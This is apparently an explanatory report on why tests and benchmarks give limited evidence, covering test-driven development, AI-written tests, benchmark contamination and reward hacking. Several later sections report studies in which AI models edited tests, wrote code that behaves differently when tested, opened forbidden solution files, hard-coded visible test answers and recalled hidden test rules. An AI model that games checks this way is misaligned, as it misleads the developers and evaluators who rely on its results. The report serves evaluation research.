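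The developer then has to claim either that the model will refuse to do the dangerous thing, or that something will stop it, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on who may use it. Both claims are harder to support by testing than the claim that the model lacks the skill, which would hold for every user and which a fairly small number of well-chosen tasks can establish. A model that has the skill must refuse every harmful request, including those reworded to get round its training. If it refuses 500 harmful requests out of 500, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6%, and the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. To show that a filter will stop the model, the developer needs evidence of how often the filter misses harmful answers.

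Evaluators have also started to look beyond tests when a developer claims that its models are still below some level of ability. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is the point where its AI makes two years of progress possible in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In September, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tried it on five tasks, according to its evaluation summary (2026). For a later assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and interviewed Anthropic's staff.

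METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The range spans Anthropic's threshold. Internal test scores were still among the main evidence, so the limits of testing still partly apply to the assessment. The assessment is also much harder for outsiders to check than a public benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

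### Writing harder tests

When the goal is to compare models, saturation is largely a fault of particular tests, which evaluators can repair by writing harder ones. The best model scores just 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of long professional tasks announced in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Rebuilding an old test can also work. Astra's score on an exploit benchmark fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*).

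A harder benchmark may not stay useful for long. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that researchers considered GLUE, a 2018 language benchmark, solved after one year. Models matched human performance on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, within two years. Tier 4 lasted 14 months. GDPx's makers plan to update it every three to six months, according to Tamindir's Turkish report on the benchmark, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Keeping it current will not be cheap, because 14 companies write the tasks and the leading model costs about $51 a task.

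A test can also fail to distinguish models because it is too hard. Every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, so those scores are as useless for ranking the models as scores of 100% would be.

A harder test is less useful for supporting safety claims, because the skill needed to do harm does not rise with the test's difficulty. If the skills measured by a saturated test are enough to break into a hospital's network, a score of 12% on a much harder test does not show that a model is safe. A low score also may not reflect a lack of skill. Tamindir reports that GDPx's makers think safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three areas where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), Astra moves from third place to first.

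Harder tests can also make models look more useful than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks suggest. Benchmarks built from unsolved research problems avoid an artificial ceiling, but a model's failure to solve one of these problems is weak evidence of a limit, because the problem may be beyond everyone.

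In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Perplexity has no pass mark and can keep falling as models improve, so it does not saturate as a set of questions does. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and that developers' figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

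## Test-driven development and the claim that it makes code correct

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test themselves, just before the code that has to pass it. The tests in the preceding sections were mostly written after the program or model they tested, and often by someone else. TDD is a core practice of Extreme Programming, a way of running software projects in short cycles with constant testing. Newcomers sometimes think TDD proves their code correct, because they write each line only when a test requires it.

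### One function, test by test

TDD repeats three steps, which programmers call red, green and refactor:

1. Write a small test for something the program can't do yet, and run it to see it fail.
2. Write just enough code to pass the new test and all the earlier ones.
3. Tidy the code without changing its behaviour, and run all the tests again.

In test-last development, by contrast, programmers build the feature first and then write tests to verify it, as *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) explains.

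Suppose a programmer needs a function that decides whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. The first test is that 2023 is not one. It fails because the function doesn't exist, and the simplest code that passes is:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return False
```

The second test is that 2024 is a leap year. It fails, so the programmer writes:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
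```

This looks silly, but TDD allows it. The programmer fakes an answer and relies on later tests to force a general rule. The third test, that 2028 is a leap year, does so. (In Python, `%` gives the remainder after division.)

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The programmer then remembers that 1900 was not a leap year and adds a fourth test:

```python
def is_leap(year):
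    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

All four tests pass, each of them failed first, and there is nothing left to tidy. But the function is wrong about 2000, which was a leap year, and about every other multiple of 400. A fifth test, for 2000, exposes the fault, and the repair is short:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 400 == 0 or (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0)
```

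Nothing in the three steps leads the programmer to try 2000, but thinking about the calendar would. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap years in every 400, and the version with four tests gives 96, so one is missing. XP123's *Example-Driven Development* warns that programmers generalise from a few examples and, if they stop testing too soon, may not discover until later that they generalised wrongly.

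The final version is correct, but the five tests don't establish that. A reader can show that it is correct by comparing the last line with the calendar's rule. Testing 400 consecutive years against a trusted list would also be enough, but only because the line's answers and the calendar's both repeat every 400 years. The line's answers repeat because it uses only the remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400.

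### What people claim for TDD

Its advocates have claimed several different benefits, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Better design: a programmer who has to call a function before writing it will notice early if it is awkward to use.
- Fast feedback: a mistake tends to show up within minutes, when the programmer has changed only a few lines.
- Protection against later breakage: the tests remain, and programmers can rerun them after every change.
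- Fewer defects: teams that use TDD release code with fewer faults than they otherwise would.
- Correctness: code that passes tests written in advance is right on every input.

The leap-year function is enough to refute the claim that test-driven development makes code correct. It is not evidence against the other claims made for test-driven development, which are about how people work and have to be tested by observing developers on the job.

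### Why writing the test first does not prove the code correct

Tests check a finite number of examples, whether the programmer writes them before or after the code. TDD makes this limit easy to see, because writing "just enough code" can mean listing the answers, as the second version did with 2024.

The programmer can also put the same misunderstanding into both the test and the code. Someone who believes that century years are never leap years might choose 2000 instead of 1900 for the fourth test, and require `is_leap(2000)` to be false. The code at that point is still `year % 4 == 0`, so the test will fail. They will then add the exception for century years, and the test will pass. They will have followed the procedure perfectly, but the code will be wrong about 2000, which was a leap year.

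TDD is much better at catching slips. In *TDD isn't a panacea* (Just Software Solutions, 2017), the programmer Anthony Williams lists the signs of a faulty test. It may pass when it should fail, keep failing after the right change, conflict with earlier tests, or force a special case that is hard to tidy up. If our programmer typed 2026 but meant 2028, code that follows the multiples-of-four rule would fail the test, and they would look again. Williams finds that the bugs that get through come mostly from cases nobody thought to check and misunderstandings of what the client wanted.

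Small steps also don't supply an algorithm. The usual example is Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In 2006 Ron Jeffries, one of the founders of Extreme Programming, wrote a series of articles in which he tried to develop a Sudoku solver by TDD. He spent much of his effort on how to represent the board, and after five articles he still had no working solver. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, published an essay called *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, with a solver of about a hundred lines. It works like this:

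1. For every square, keep a list of the digits that are still possible.
2. If a square has only one possible digit, remove that digit from the other squares in its row, column and box. If a digit has only one possible place in a row, column or box, put it there. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. If some squares are still open, take one with the fewest possible digits and try each of them in turn, going back to the second step each time. Abandon any attempt that leaves a square with no possible digit.

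The second step removes only digits that can't be part of a solution, given the choices so far, and the third tries every digit that remains. Given enough time, the method will therefore find a solution if one exists. Unlike a test, which covers one puzzle, this argument covers every puzzle. But it applies only to the method, and Norvig could still have made a mistake in the code, so he was right to include a few tests of his own.

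Critics of TDD have made a lot of this contrast, but it is one anecdote about two people. Norvig had co-written the standard textbook on artificial intelligence and knew this kind of search well. Nobody knows whether Jeffries would have done better without TDD, and a programmer who already had Norvig's method in mind could have built it test by test. The story does illustrate that a failing test for a hard puzzle shows that the solver doesn't work yet but gives little help with making it work.

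### What its defenders say

Most experienced defenders of TDD do not claim that tests prove code correct. Advocates of Extreme Programming grant that Dijkstra was formally right to say that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. They call the statement misleading, though, because nothing gives complete certainty, not even inspection or proof. They argue that a large set of tests specified by the customer can still make everyone very confident that nothing important is broken. They ask whether you would rather spend six months using a word processor that has been extensively tested and repaired or one that has never been tested. The tested one is the obvious choice because it is likely to have fewer faults, but it can still have some.

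Many programmers value TDD mainly for how it helps them work. Concrete examples let them make steady progress, with less anxiety, on a problem they don't fully understand, and leave them with usable tests. XP123 argues that these tests were never meant to do a tester's job. When someone described a good TDD test to the testing expert James Bach, he said he would never write it because it was too small. A tester wants to learn about the state of the program, while a TDD programmer wants help writing the next part.

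Wayne defends TDD with reservations in *Why TDD Isn't Crap*. He says that Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham developed it as a design technique. He finds it more useful for testing and thinks design should start before coding. If pressed, he would say that TDD probably reduces defects, and he recommends combining it with other methods.

One of those methods is property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks that a general property holds for each. Wayne had a function that split an arithmetic expression such as 10**2+3 into its parts, and he tested that joining the parts restored the original. This one test replaced ten tests written by hand and showed that the function lost the final digit in expressions such as 2**10, a mistake the hand-written tests had missed. He sometimes writes such tests before the code, so TDD does not limit a programmer to single examples, although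 the tool still tries only finitely many inputs.

### The evidence on defects and productivity

The best-known industrial study is *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, by Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008). It covers one team at IBM and three at Microsoft. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the researchers compared each team with one that did not use TDD but worked on the same product, in the same languages and under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew at the time that they would be studied.

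The differences were large. Defect density, the number of defects for a given amount of code, was lower in every TDD team than in its comparison team. *Study on benefits of TDD* tabulates the ratios, which correspond to these reductions:

| Team | Reduction in defect density |
|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 39% |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% |

TDD also took longer. The IBM team estimated the extra time at 15–20%, and Wayne puts it at roughly 25% overall, but Nagappan and colleagues describe these estimates as subjective. The estimates also leave out maintenance after release, where having fewer defects should recover some of the extra time.

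Other IBM studies had similar results. Maximilien and Williams, in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, reported a defect rate about 50% lower than that of a similar system, with minimal loss of productivity. Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, followed an IBM team that used TDD for five years and ten releases and sustained its improvement in quality. The three studies are not independent, because Maximilien and Williams co-wrote all of them.

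A case study also can't separate TDD from other differences between teams. Nobody assigned the teams at random, and those that chose TDD may have been more careful in general. The first IBM study compared TDD with ad hoc unit testing, so the gain may have come from testing more thoroughly rather than from testing first.

Experiments can separate these explanations, but they usually use small tasks. George and Williams had 24 professional programmers write a small program in pairs. The programs written with TDD passed 18% more of the researchers' functional tests but took 16% longer to write. Wayne adds that programmers who didn't have to write tests first often forgot to write any, so this experiment partly compared testing with not testing.

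Fucci and colleagues examined the process more closely in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), using 82 records of 39 professionals doing programming tasks. Short, even cycles were associated with better quality and productivity, but whether the programmers wrote the test or the code first made no important difference. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020) combined 12 experiments in universities and companies and found slightly better code when participants wrote tests after each small piece of code rather than before it. The participants were new to TDD, however, so the result may not apply to programmers with years of practice in it.

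Rafique and Mišić's 2013 meta-analysis pooled roughly 25 experiments and found that, on average, TDD improved quality a little and had little or no discernible effect on productivity. Two systematic reviews, of 32 and 41 studies, also found that TDD improved quality but not productivity, according to *An Empirical Assessment on Affective Reactions of Novice Developers* (2019).

The claim about design has less support. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (2017) compared one TDD project with two in which programmers wrote tests last. The TDD project had significantly better test coverage, but its design was not clearly better.

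TDD probably reduces defects, mainly by making programmers work in small steps and write the tests. But even the Visual Studio team had 9% as many defects as its comparison team, and presumably most of its defects were in code that had passed the programmers' own tests.

### When AI agents write both the code and the tests

People who ask an AI model to write tests for existing code usually skip the red step. The tests pass at once, so nobody learns whether they can fail. If a model writes tests to match the leap-year function that mishandles 2000, it may well include one that requires `is_leap(2000)` to be false. That test records what the code already does, so passing it adds almost nothing to our confidence in the code.

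A programmer can recover some of the missing evidence by temporarily breaking the code to see whether the test fails, which is a small manual mutation test. They can also have the agent follow TDD, provided that someone reads each test, sees it fail, and checks that the agent did not change it while making it pass. Someone who only watches the results switch between red and green learns little more than they would from tests written after the code. A test that fails at first can still require the wrong answer, as the test for 2000 did.

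*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) describes a test that could not detect the fault it was meant to catch. A function looked up an item in three ways, in order of priority, and the test was supposed to show that an exact match came first. But the test data contained only one item, which the third method would also find. When Leith's team deleted the exact-match lookup from the code, the test still passed.

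Such tests were rare in Leith's sample, and people wrote them too. He took tests that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a tool it developed over several weeks, and compared them with tests from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects with mostly human-written tests. He undid the code change that each test accompanied and checked whether the test then failed. It did in 96.6% of cases for Claude, 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. Some of these results are trivial, because undoing a change that introduced a new function makes any test of that function fail. When he instead planted small faults in the changed lines, Claude's tests detected 53.2% of them, Django's 48.0% and Pandas's 45.0%. Leith concludes that tests written by recent Claude models are no weaker than those of the two human projects.

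Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They had four models write test suites from a description of a requested change, without seeing any implementation of it. They then ran each suite on a correct human implementation and, where they had one, on a wrong implementation by the same model:

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human code | Suites that failed the wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
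|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

The detection rates for wrong code are based on very few projects. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 runs from 23% to 78%, so the ranking of the models means little. The rates for correct code are more reliable and very low, so an agent that trusted these suites would often try to fix code that was already correct.

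Both findings can be true because the studies measured different properties. Leith scored only tests that already passed on the committed code. If Claude had written a test that required the wrong thing, it would normally have seen the test fail and changed either the test or the code before committing. Cuadron and Gupta ran the test suites on code that the model that wrote them had never seen, so any requirement it had invented or misread could cause a false failure.

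They also judged whole suites, whereas Leith judged single tests. If each test in a suite of 20 independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole suite has only about a 36% chance of being right. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) fits this explanation. Its coding agents wrote tests from specifications for 165 applications. The tests were largely valid, but even the best agent's suites detected only just over half of the faulty programs, each of which violated one requirement.

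Leith's method also doesn't check whether the expected answer was right. The mistaken test for 2000 would do well on it, because that test passes on the wrong leap-year function and fails when someone removes the exception for centuries. A test like that protects existing behaviour against later change, even when the behaviour is wrong.

When a coding agent's own tests pass, that is only weak evidence that its code is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to programs in stages, and researchers checked each stage with hidden tests. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Stages where the agent's own tests passed were therefore only about two percentage points more likely to pass the hidden tests than stages overall.

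Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why agents submitted incorrect engineering code in 249 runs. AI judges classified the failures, so the percentages are approximate, and a run could have more than one type of failure. In 73.1% of the runs the agent's tests covered too little, and in 70.3% the agent relied on general consistency checks that incorrect code could also pass. In 28.5% the tests shared an error with the code, a long-standing problem when the same person writes both and misunderstands the task. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often tests mislead agents overall.

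Having a different model write the tests might help, especially since the model that writes the best code doesn't always write the best tests. When models worked in a single pass, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often (87.1% of attempts), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected the planted errors, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. Hamdi and colleagues then paired the two, with one writing the code and the other testing it without seeing the source. In the best results, the chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any single agent they tried. But neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra was among those single agents, so the gain may have come from using stronger models rather than separating the roles.

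Asking a model to review finished code is a poor substitute. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of right and wrong implementations, and even the best model accepted the right one and rejected the wrong one in only 18.8% of pairs. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'.

External checks helped more. Cuadron and Gupta had ten agents work through chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. When the researchers told them after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let them try one repair, the average rose to 59%. The verification used hidden tests based on those of the projects' own developers.

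## Systems trained or tuned to pass the tests

A coding agent that learns only that its code failed some hidden test can't tailor a fix to that test. AI developers often have much more information about the tests. They may choose between versions of a model by benchmark score, train on text that contains the benchmark's questions, or use test results to guide training.

A pass is evidence that a system is good only to the extent that good systems pass more often than bad ones. If 90% of good systems pass a test and 10% of bad ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is good by nine. Anything that helps bad systems pass lowers that factor. Once they pass as often as good ones, a pass is no evidence that a system is good, even if the test has not changed.

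### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of questions of a certain kind correctly, and runs them on a benchmark of 500 such questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version will score about 73%. On 500 new questions, it would still average 70%.

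| Equally good versions tried | Expected top score, 500 questions | Expected top score, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 71% | 74% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | 75% | 86% |

Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. They also differ in ability, and if their true success rates vary about as much as luck makes their scores vary, roughly half of the winner's lead is real. Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, but the developer should test it again on unused questions and report the new score.

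### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident when developers collect text from the web, because they pick up copies of benchmarks and blog posts that work through the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that the questions can also enter through collections of practice questions used in later training, or because developers include them deliberately to raise a score. OpenAI gave growing contamination as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

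Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they usually look for contamination by comparing scores:

- **Fresh questions.** Evaluators write new questions in the style of the old ones. A much lower score on the new set suggests that the model had seen the old set, unless the new questions are harder.
- **Questions dated after training.** Evaluators compare problems published before the developer finished collecting data with problems published later. The comparison has to start again with each new model.
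- **Rewritten questions.** Evaluators change a question so that its right answer changes too. A model that recalls the old answer will get the new question wrong.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a comparison of the last kind on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When the requirements or starting code changed, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any agent, so these drops alone don't prove contamination.

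Much stronger evidence comes from models that write out test questions that were not in their prompts. The same researchers tested four base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no further training. They gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and the answer stored with it word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

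The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The recalculated score is too low to be a fair estimate of ERNIE's ability, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 80.1% of the questions leaked. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the rest. We can't tell from the scores whether the leak added little or whether many of the other questions were also in the training data but the model didn't reproduce them exactly.

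To measure how exposure to the answers affects a model's score, a researcher has to control which answers the model is trained on. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one. Singh trained two copies of a model for each type of task, each with the answers to a different half of the tasks. On tasks whose answers were left out of their training, the copies were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language.

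Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and restructuring the database or data format still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Testing a model on reworded questions with the same answers can therefore miss contamination. The size of the gain is specific to these two models and this training, which repeated each record 32 times.

Training data can also contain a test problem in completely different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a sample of the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems they checked from Codeforces. No filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

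They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had held back. Even when only four training items in 10,000 were reworded questions, roughly the natural rate in Olmo's data, accuracy on the held-back half rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. If the result holds more widely, a model can do well on questions it has never seen because it has practised on very similar ones, and still lack the general skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.

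### Test results as the training signal

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the scores often come from tests. If a wrong program passes the tests, it gets the same score as a correct one, so a model that first passed this way by chance can learn to do it regularly.

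This is one source of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by satisfying the scorer without doing the intended task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, took shortcuts at a rate of 13.9%, while a comparison model without that training did so at a rate of 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero, so a model can be very capable without taking shortcuts, at least on tasks of this difficulty. Models with rates near zero took shortcuts more often on harder versions.

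A model may learn the contents of hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands. An AI judge looked for cases where an agent, while working, stated a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in anything the agent had been able to read. It flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on one.

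In a separate probe, the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It gave the ranges that the hidden tests checked for all four voices, although the task didn't mention any ranges. A trained musician could guess them, so this example isn't conclusive. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain away.

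### How often models satisfy the tests without doing the task

Reward hacks are usually hard to tell from honest solutions, but researchers can set tasks that have no honest solution. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A test might, for example, require the wrong answer to a sum. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking those rules. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running.

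On tasks from SWE-bench whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. When a single test had a wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the time on short contest problems. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and report faulty tests.

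Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, studied newer models on tasks that could be done honestly. They placed a folder with the solution and the tests among the agent's files in each of 89 tasks, and recorded whether the agent opened those files:

| Model | No warning | Warned to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |
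| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The rates without a warning are open to dispute. A notice in the folder described the contents but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found and used the reference solution. An agent that opens the files after a warning has less excuse. The middle column is also closest to normal practice, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet.

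Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat on tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of single features but not tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

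Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since a weak model may fail hidden tests because it can't make the features it writes work together. Their results show that visible tests overrate weak models more than strong ones, but not that weak models exploit the tests more. With OpenAI's Codex, always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the widest gap, although the same strategy did comparatively well with another agent.

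How often a model cheats on one kind of task is also a poor guide to how often it cheats on another. When Roth and colleagues ran ImpossibleBench on four of their models, each exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of tasks. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none did so in more than 2% of tasks. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A stronger model can find and use more loopholes, but whether it does so seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions.

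Task difficulty also affects cheating, but not always in the same direction. Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, where an honest solution was presumably harder to find. On ImpossibleBench, where no task could be solved honestly, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on the harder ones took a better understanding of the code.

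### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Reward hacking can make a measurement almost meaningless even when the evaluators detect it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In some runs, for instance, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

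The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the second interval is so wide.

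METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Training against a test and validating on it

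METR usually withholds credit after the fact. A developer with a detector for bad behaviour can go further and train the model until the detector stops finding any, or use the detector only to accept or reject finished models. There is a good argument that the second use preserves more of the detector's value as a test.

Suppose that one in ten of a developer's ideas for training a trustworthy model works. A test passes 90% of trustworthy models and 10% of untrustworthy ones. If the developer trains a model without using the test, and it then passes, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it is trustworthy:

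(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose the developer penalises failures of the test during training. Training will keep changing a failing model until it passes. If hiding the problem takes a small change and removing it takes a large one, training will probably hide it. In the extreme case, every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is trustworthy is back at 10%.

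Training a model to pass a test can teach it the property being tested or only a way to pass, depending on which is easier to learn. Training on addition problems can produce a model that adds, because with enough varied sums a general method may be easier to learn than the separate answers. The risk that a model learns only to pass is greatest for properties such as honesty, where it can pass a particular test without having the property at all.

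If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, about 18% of models will pass, so getting one that passes will take five or six attempts on average. This process selects for passing, but it doesn't alter any model to make it pass. When the attempts are independent, the first model to pass is a random draw from the models that pass, and half of those are trustworthy.

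The objection is stronger when the attempts share a weakness. For example, there may be an even chance that a fifth of the developer's ideas work and an even chance that none do. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only about 21%, because nine failures suggest that none of the ideas work and that the tenth model passed despite being untrustworthy. A developer who reports only the pass has left out important evidence.

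Developers who study why a model failed a test and choose the next training method accordingly are also optimising against the test, though more slowly and less precisely than a training algorithm would. A poor test also remains weak evidence when it is used for validation. If only 1% of models are trustworthy, and they pass twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is trustworthy to about 2%.

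### Keeping a test useful

The most common precaution is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, publishes its scores but not its live test questions, on the ground that contamination cannot be undone. But outsiders then can't reproduce the results or check the answer key for mistakes.

Running a test can also leak its private questions, because an evaluator who uses a developer's servers has to send the questions there. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* describes an unconfirmed allegation from October 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax collected questions in this way from a benchmark that publishes only about 600 of its 6,000. A pseudonymous critic altered one question and reported that MiniMax's model still gave the original answer, while other models answered the altered version correctly. But the question was one of the public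 ones, which could have entered the model's training data from anywhere, so the experiment doesn't show that private questions leaked.

Newly written questions have no exact copies in the training data for a while. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never added them to the public projects they are based on, to limit contamination. Scores on DeepSWE still fell when researchers modified the tasks. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new public benchmarks into other collections and discussions, where the next model's developers may collect them. The MuSR experiment also suggests that keeping questions secret or writing new ones doesn't help much if the training data contains many problems of the same type.

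Limiting repeated use of a test addresses a different problem, which is that a developer who keeps submitting new versions may eventually get a bad one to pass. Suppose the evaluator draws the test questions at random, and each bad model has one chance in 1,000 of passing by luck. A developer who learns only that each version failed, and stops at the first pass, could have planned the whole series in advance, because the results give no guidance on what to change. Ten bad versions therefore have at most about one chance in 100 of producing a lucky pass. If the evaluator also reveals which questions each version got wrong, the developer can tailor the next version to those questions, and the chance that a bad version passes can exceed one in 100.

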